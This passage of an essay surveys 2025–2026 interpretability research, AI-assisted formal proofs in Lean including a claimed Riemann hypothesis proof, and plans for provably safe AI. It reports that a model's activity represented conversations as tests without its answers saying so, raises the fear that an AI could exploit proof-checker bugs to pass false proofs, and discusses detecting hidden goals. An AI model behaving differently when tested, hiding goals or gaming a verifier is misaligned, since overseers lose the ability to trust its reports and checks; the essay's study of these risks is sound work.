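| Features that stay the same when training starts from different random weights | Often under 50% | Barez and colleagues |
| Features that are almost never active in a badly tuned autoencoder | 10–50% | Barez and colleagues |
| True features found by three of the four leading designs | 7–9% | Korznikov and colleagues |

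When researchers study a single prompt, they add corrections that nobody can interpret to make the replacement match the original exactly. The autoencoder designs that missed over 90% of the true features still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activity. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders were at least useful for detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. The autoencoders' features transferred to the new prompts less well than ordinary linear probes, which also needed little compute. The team cut back its basic research on autoencoders, and by the end of the year it had given up its goal of reverse-engineering whole networks (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision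 for Interpretability*). It now picks specific safety problems and judges its methods by whether they help solve them.

This was a sensible response to the results, but a probe can only test for something that somebody has already thought of. With an autoencoder or an attribution graph, researchers can find things they weren't looking for, as they did with the rhymes.

### Descriptions in English

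A practical advance in 2026 was to describe a network's activity in sentences instead of lists of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe the activity in English and another to rebuild it from the description alone. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. The rebuilt activity captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the original.

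Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than Haiku, before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The method also revealed cases in which the model's activity represented the conversation as a test, although its answers didn't mention this. This matters because a model might behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

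But the descriptions can include made-up details, such as a king whom a passage about a royal dynasty never mentions. The researchers also changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of the carrot poem, converted the edited description back into activity and put that into the model. The rhyme changed only about half the time. Barez and colleagues cite a separate test by Karvonen and colleagues, in which AI agents predicted a model's behaviour no better with tools for reading its activity than by reading its transcripts.

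### Were the units readable all along?

Nick Cammarata, who helped find some of the early evidence for superposition, now thinks the field misread it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that most units have a clear meaning. The car and cat unit, for example, responded to a V shape common to both. Other units start with one meaning and extend to related ones. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy" and later to "do it yourself". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of units in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting their positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, a project of Cammarata's had put the interpretable share in an older model at about 1.7%. Cammarata warns that the new figure depends on what counts as one job.

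*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) provides some independent support for this. It examined the kind of features that make up a replacement model and found that many of them closely track a single unit, which researchers could have read directly instead.

Even when researchers understand what each unit in a network does, they may not be able to explain why the network produced a particular output. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models to see how many units each one needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

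Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, where space is scarcer, and not in the units that Cammarata studied. If so, both sides could be right about the part of the network they looked at.

Interpretability research now covers larger models. In 2023 the best complete example was a network with one layer, and by 2026 a company could get rough English descriptions of what a leading model was representing before it went on sale. It is less clear whether researchers can explain a larger share of what such a model does, since none of these studies repeated the 2025 count of prompts on a newer model. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center as estimating that less than 0.01% of the best models'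 inner workings are understood. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because researchers can recognise a unit's meaning without knowing its role in the network's calculations. The same summary reports that Nanda found the essay interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

### How complete an account could be

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is among the optimists. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025) set the company a goal of being able to detect most of a model's problems reliably by 2027. This is a more plausible target than a complete account of how the model works, much as a doctor can find most tumours with a scanner without knowing how the brain works. The audit of Opus 4.6 shows that the tools can find some problems. But their descriptions invent details and their graphs work on a quarter of prompts, so in the published results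 they were not close to detecting most problems reliably.

The work on Haiku gives some support to Hillis's suspicion that many systems have no simple explanation. Its most consistent finding was the model's complexity, and Lindsey and colleagues concluded that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe its mechanisms faithfully. This is unsurprising, because much of what a language model has learned is particular facts, such as the melting point of tin and the plot of *Hamlet*, that don't all follow from one short theory. The modular addition network has a four-step explanation because its task has a short solution.

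A full account of a large model might therefore look rather like Cyc, with tens of millions of entries that a person can examine individually but not grasp as a whole. Optimists can answer that an explanation doesn't have to be short if software can search it, and Cammarata wants AI agents to run the experiments in very large numbers. People would then depend on one opaque system to understand another, although they could still check individual claims by intervening in the network. The sceptics are probably right that no compact explanation of a large model exists, but interpretability could be very useful without one.

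### What partial results are good for

Of the four reasons for wanting understanding, partial results best serve the scientific one. A single well-tested mechanism is a discovery even if the rest of the network remains unexplained. For example, researchers could learn that Haiku chooses rhymes in advance without having a full account of the model. But this kind of work explains how one network does something, and McCarthy wanted to know what intelligence requires in general.

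Partial results help somewhat with correcting a network's behaviour. Developers could use the descriptions of Opus 4.6 to see where to look for the cause of the Russian answers, and could then fix the training data by ordinary means. Partial results help less with predicting behaviour in untested conditions, because the mechanism that matters there may be one nobody has found. Karvonen's result also suggests this.

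A method that explains only part of a powerful system's network may find a bad goal, but it can't show that there isn't one. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden goal, and that a method finds a quarter of these goals and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing in a particular model, the chance that the model has a hidden goal falls only from 10% to about 7.7%. If the method found 95% of hidden goals, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly said of their own tools that a failure to find problems would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe.

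## Learned systems whose results are checked by logic

Interpretability researchers look inside a network partly to find out whether they can trust its output. Sometimes people can check the output without explaining the network, as they could with Hillis's evolved sorters. Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so no amount of testing can establish them, but a proof is finite and a computer can check it. In the most successful neurosymbolic systems, which combine a learned network with explicit symbolic machinery, the network searches for a proof and a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step.

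### A short proof in Lean

Lean began at Microsoft in 2013 and is now the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). The proof below shows that the sum of two even numbers is even, and it needs no theorems from Mathlib.

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + k

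theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

Under the definition, a number is even when it equals some whole number `k` added to itself. The theorem assumes that `m` and `n` are even and names these assumptions `hm` and `hn`. The proof comes after the first `by`. Each of its three lines is a tactic, a command that brings the proof closer to completion.

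| Tactic | Facts available afterwards | Still to prove |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | `m` is even, `n` is even | `m + n` is even |
| `obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm` | `m = a + a`, `n` is even | `m + n` is even |
| `obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn` | `m = a + a`, `n = b + b` | `m + n` is even |
| `exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩` | | Nothing |

The last tactic supplies `a + b` as the required `k`. This leaves the equation `m + n = (a + b) + (a + b)`, which `omega`, a built-in procedure for whole-number arithmetic, proves from the available facts. With `a` instead, the equation would be `m + n = a + a`, which is false unless `b` is 0, so `omega` would fail and Lean would report an error.

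A tactic is an ordinary program and may contain mistakes, so Lean doesn't assume its output is correct. The tactics build a complete proof in Lean's basic logic, and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks that proof against a fixed set of rules. Whether Lean accepts the proof depends only on the kernel, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Solvers to Research*. The kernel applies the same rules whether a professor, a student or an opaque neural network chose the tactics.

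### How the checker trains the network

In a learned prover, a network chooses the tactics. A typical system works like this:

1. Lean gives the network the available facts and whatever is still to prove, as text.
2. The network proposes several tactics, each with a probability.
3. Lean runs them. Some fail with an error, and the others lead to new states.
4. A search program picks a promising state and goes back to step 1, until nothing is left to prove or time runs out.
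5. The kernel checks the finished proof.
6. If the kernel accepts it, training makes the network more likely to propose those tactics in similar states.

This score is much harder to game than a human rater's judgment, because a rater may reward a confident argument with a gap in it. But a proof that is complete except for one step earns no credit from the kernel, and the same difficulty made Friedberg's search for machine code fail. Researchers get around it by starting with a network that has already learned from human proofs, and by supplying problems of many levels of difficulty so that the network can always solve some of them.

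Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was the first well-documented system to combine learning with logical checking at a high level. Thomas Hubert and colleagues described it in *Nature*, and Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) class it as neuro-symbolic in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*. DeepMind used a language model to turn about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof practised by trying to prove or disprove each statement. Some were mistranslated, but it could still practise on them. It lost a point for every tactic it used, which favoured short proofs. For the hardest problems, it generated many variations and trained on them before returning to the original.

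DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, together scored 28 of 42 points, equal to a silver medal and one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. The comparison is not quite fair to the students, because experts first translated the problems into formal language and some solutions took up to three days, while students get nine hours.

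More recently, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. By Hales's figures, an earlier human-written formal proof about the densest way to stack spheres took 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a human effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024. His blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), explains that Claude followed a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles's argument rather than the more modern route Buzzard was taking.

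Claude was translating mathematics that people had already worked out. A few days later, OpenAI announced a new result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is the question of whether the equations for flowing liquids can break down. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on the theory of computing, reports that OpenAI had fully formulated the solution in Lean.

### Proofs about software

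A program is also a formal object, so people can prove things about what it will do. In the early 1960s McCarthy argued that programmers should write such proofs and have a computer check them, instead of testing a program until they stopped finding mistakes. For decades these proofs were too laborious for most software. The correctness proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

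Learned provers could greatly reduce the work this takes. Lean can check proofs about programs as well as proofs in mathematics, and a network can now write very large formal proofs quickly. Claude took 11 days to write one of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Testing can't replace such proofs. A 16-byte input has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion of them a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. A proof covers every value, including the rare ones that cause failures and that thousands of tests can miss.

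But a proof rules out only the failures its statement covers. A tax program proved free of memory errors can still charge the wrong amount. To rule that out, somebody would have to write the tax law as a formal specification, and lawyers would probably disagree about parts of it.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most important result of this method so far concerns the zeta function. For a number `s` greater than 1, this function is the sum

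`ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …`

When `s` is 2, the total is about 1.645. The sum uses every whole number, but Leonhard Euler found that a product with one factor for each prime gives the same value. As Dunn (2026) explains in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, this is why the function carries information about how the primes are distributed. Mathematicians later extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other input where it is 0 has a real part of ½. If so, the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a large number is about as small as it could be. Mathematicians have published thousands of theorems that depend on the conjecture.

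On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He posted a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean, about 17 million lines with no comments. Drawing on the note, Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the argument derives from a method that proves a similar statement in a simpler setting, using polynomials that are zero "many times over" at one point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this, and Alpöge credited Claude with the decisive idea for imitating it. In an earlier attempt that Anthropic described, Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but produced a partial result as a by-product.

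There was no ordinary paper. Claude had drafted a prose version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge called it a "massive, unreadable travesty of 'slop'", according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), and did not publish it. Alpöge also admitted not having mastered large parts of the argument.

### How the checkers settled it in a day

The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof the next day. Their statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), follows four questions that Buzzard had set out a week earlier:

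1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement and not a slightly different one?
4. Do independent checkers accept the proof?

A computer can't answer the opening question. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gave an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that `aⁿ + bⁿ` never equals `cⁿ` for positive whole numbers when `n` is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the example is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A statement can also be correct without being the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 290 papers with Lean code in October, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the main theorem. The statement of one theorem, which classifies an enormous family of algebraic structures, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library,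 and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in this respect. Mathlib already had a one-line statement of it, which experts had vetted long before Alpöge's proof. The statement excludes the zeros at −2, −4 and so on, as well as the point 1, where the zeta function has no true value. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's files prove exactly this statement.

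Some people still feared that an AI model might use a bug in a proof checker to pass off a false proof. In 2026 models became very good at finding such bugs, including in Lean's kernel. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the programmer Joachim Breitner reported never having seen an AI agent attempt this without being asked. Breitner nevertheless wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof, relative to ordinary set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

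In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) had logged the results from two proof checkers by the evening of the release. Con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in just over three minutes on a large computer. Nanoda, written by a different programmer in a different language, also accepted them all, in 28 minutes. The theorem is proved, and the evidence for it is stronger than for most textbook theorems, whose proofs a few referees read once.

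In the same week, Alessandro Masullo posted a 940-page proof of the hypothesis, written without AI. Mathematicians could read it, unlike the correct proof, but it was wrong. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their coding agents put it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

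### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

A few days after the release, Buzzard told The Register that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", a remark McBurnett quotes. The lack of an explanation mattered because most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. They wanted a proof partly to be certain, but also because they expected its ideas to explain the primes.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more cases than one person realistically could. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, says the controversy over this proof showed that a proof can certify a conclusion without explaining it. He also recalls that in 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined a machine that could decide any mathematical question. Rav thought it would leave out most of what mathematicians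 get from proofs, such as new methods and connections between problems.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further and object to the word "proof". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that people must be able to understand a proof and share it. They accept that ordinary proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, but they think proof is special because a reader who understands one has a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word.

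They are right about what is missing, but "empty" is too strong. Thousands of results that depended on the Riemann hypothesis now hold outright, whether or not anyone understands why it is true. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check, which requires trusting the software but not Alpöge. Most mathematicians already trust long proofs outside their specialism. Very few have worked through Wiles's 129 pages on Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody says the theorem is therefore unproved. The difference is that a few people understood Wiles's argument from the beginning.

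Tao (2026) warned in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, published in August, three months before the Riemann proof, that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that nobody could explain. He thinks mathematicians should give less credit for being first to a proof and more for what he calls digesting it, which includes explaining it, refereeing it and eventually working it into textbooks. His rule of thumb is that a result shouldn't be published unless its authors can give a clear, expert talk on it. By this rule, a formally verified proof that no human can explain is incomplete.

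This is a better proposal than redefining "proof", because it separates whether a theorem is true from what deserves a reward. It may be hard to enforce, since companies and ambitious researchers will still want to be the first to announce famous results. Tao also warns that polished explanations can be poor ones. When people write up a proof, the places where they struggled tend to show, so readers know to slow down there. In AI-written mathematics, there are often pages on trivial steps and little on the new idea.

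Hales, unlike some mathematicians, values mathematics chiefly for its reliability rather than its explanations, and he has good reason to. The referees of his 1998 proof about stacking spheres worked on it for several years and could say only that they were 99% certain it was right, which is why he spent so long on the formal version.

### Studying a proof after it is certified

Defenders of machine proofs reply that the first version can be improved. Once Lean has accepted a proof, people or AI systems can cut it, rearrange it and try simpler arguments, and Lean immediately flags any change that breaks the proof. In a long prose proof, any simplification might introduce a mistake that nobody notices for years.

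This happened quickly with the Riemann proof. McBurnett reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote it in about 300,000 lines, less than 2% of the original, and added a reading guide. Even that would fill about 7,500 pages at forty lines a page, but mathematicians have also begun to publish more readable accounts:

| Author | Account |
|---|---|
| Michael Rubinstein, directing several AI systems | 265 pages on the original proof, then a 45-page outline of the shortened one |
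| Jimmie Adriazola, with Claude | 73 pages that state which steps they take on trust |
| Bartosz Naskręcki | An interactive map of the proof with links to the Lean code |

The company Axiom extended the method to a broader version of the hypothesis within ten days, though its result depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet formalised in Lean for this purpose. On 1 December, Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) described hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof.

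An encouraging precedent began in 2020, when Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, asked for help checking a proof of his own that he did not fully trust. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that Johan Commelin, who led the work in Lean, worried that other mathematicians would be unimpressed because they already believed Scholze. The project confirmed the theorem, and Commelin's team also found a simplification. Scholze said that he had come to understand what made his own argument work.

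But Scholze had a considerable advantage because he had invented the argument and knew what it was for. People have to recover the ideas behind the Riemann proof from the result, and two weeks is far too short to judge whether they can. A short proof may still be hard to learn from, and an account written by an AI system can be fluent without being illuminating.

People who favour learning can fairly take credit for the discovery, which generations of mathematicians had failed to make. But the proof could be trusted only because Lean had checked it, which supports people who favour logic. No referee could reasonably have been expected to read Alpöge's 250,000 pages. Neither the training nor the checking provided the understanding McCarthy wanted. He had complained that chess programs substituted computation for understanding, and he would have had two complaints here: mathematicians didn't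 know why the theorem was true, and the Lean files don't record how Claude came up with its ideas. Even a perfect explanation of the proof would address only the first complaint.

Logic also has a smaller role in these systems than McCarthy had planned for it. In his Advice Taker, inference was supposed to decide what to do. Here, a network does nearly all the creative work, and logic rejects its mistakes at the end. This is closer to the hybrid that Marcus has long argued for, except that the symbolic part is an existing tool separate from the network.

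### Why this does not yet make AI safe

A proof checker can help only when somebody can state the question formally. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line, but nobody has a formal statement of whether a patient should have an operation or whether a news article is fair. Much of what people want from a human-level machine involves questions like the last two. Jiang and colleagues stress that even in mathematics, a checked proof doesn't show that the formal statement captures the intended problem.

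Some researchers nevertheless hope to prove that powerful AI systems are safe. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that this is the only way to control machines much more intelligent than people, because a proof is equally valid however clever the system that wrote it. David Dalrymple and colleagues gave a more detailed plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It needs three parts:

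- A world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or at least a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Lean and the networks that write proofs for it have brought the verifier much closer. They also suggest a way to avoid the hardest part, proving something about billions of weights. The network could remain opaque if the system attached a proof to each plan or program it produced and a checker blocked any whose proof failed, as Lean's kernel rejects bad proofs.

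The other two parts are much further off. Suppose a laboratory has a machine that makes DNA to order. Engineers could probably prove that its software refuses every sequence on a list of known dangerous viruses. But to prove that the machine will never make anything harmful, they would need a mathematical description of harm and a model of how any possible sequence would behave in a human body, and biologists are nowhere near having these.

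Even a correct proof about software applies only to an idealised computer. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program could change data it had no permission to touch by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows of a memory chip until electrical interference altered the data. Every instruction was legitimate, so a proof based on the usual description of memory would not have revealed the problem. Thompson's evolved circuit had relied on similar physical effects, though no one had intended it to.

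Supporters of guaranteed safety can answer that a world model can cover only a narrow task, such as running a water pump, and make cautious assumptions about everything else. This is reasonable and could be valuable for power stations or medical devices. It works less well for a general assistant, which may encounter almost any situation. Its designers face McCarthy's qualification problem again, this time with a capable system searching for possibilities they forgot to exclude.

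A learned system could also write the world model, which would save people the labour that Cyc required. Somebody would still have to judge whether the model was accurate, which has already proved difficult for 5,600 lines of mathematical definitions. A kernel can confirm that a conclusion follows from the model, but people can find out whether the model is right only by comparing it with what happens, and they can't do that for conditions they haven't yet observed.
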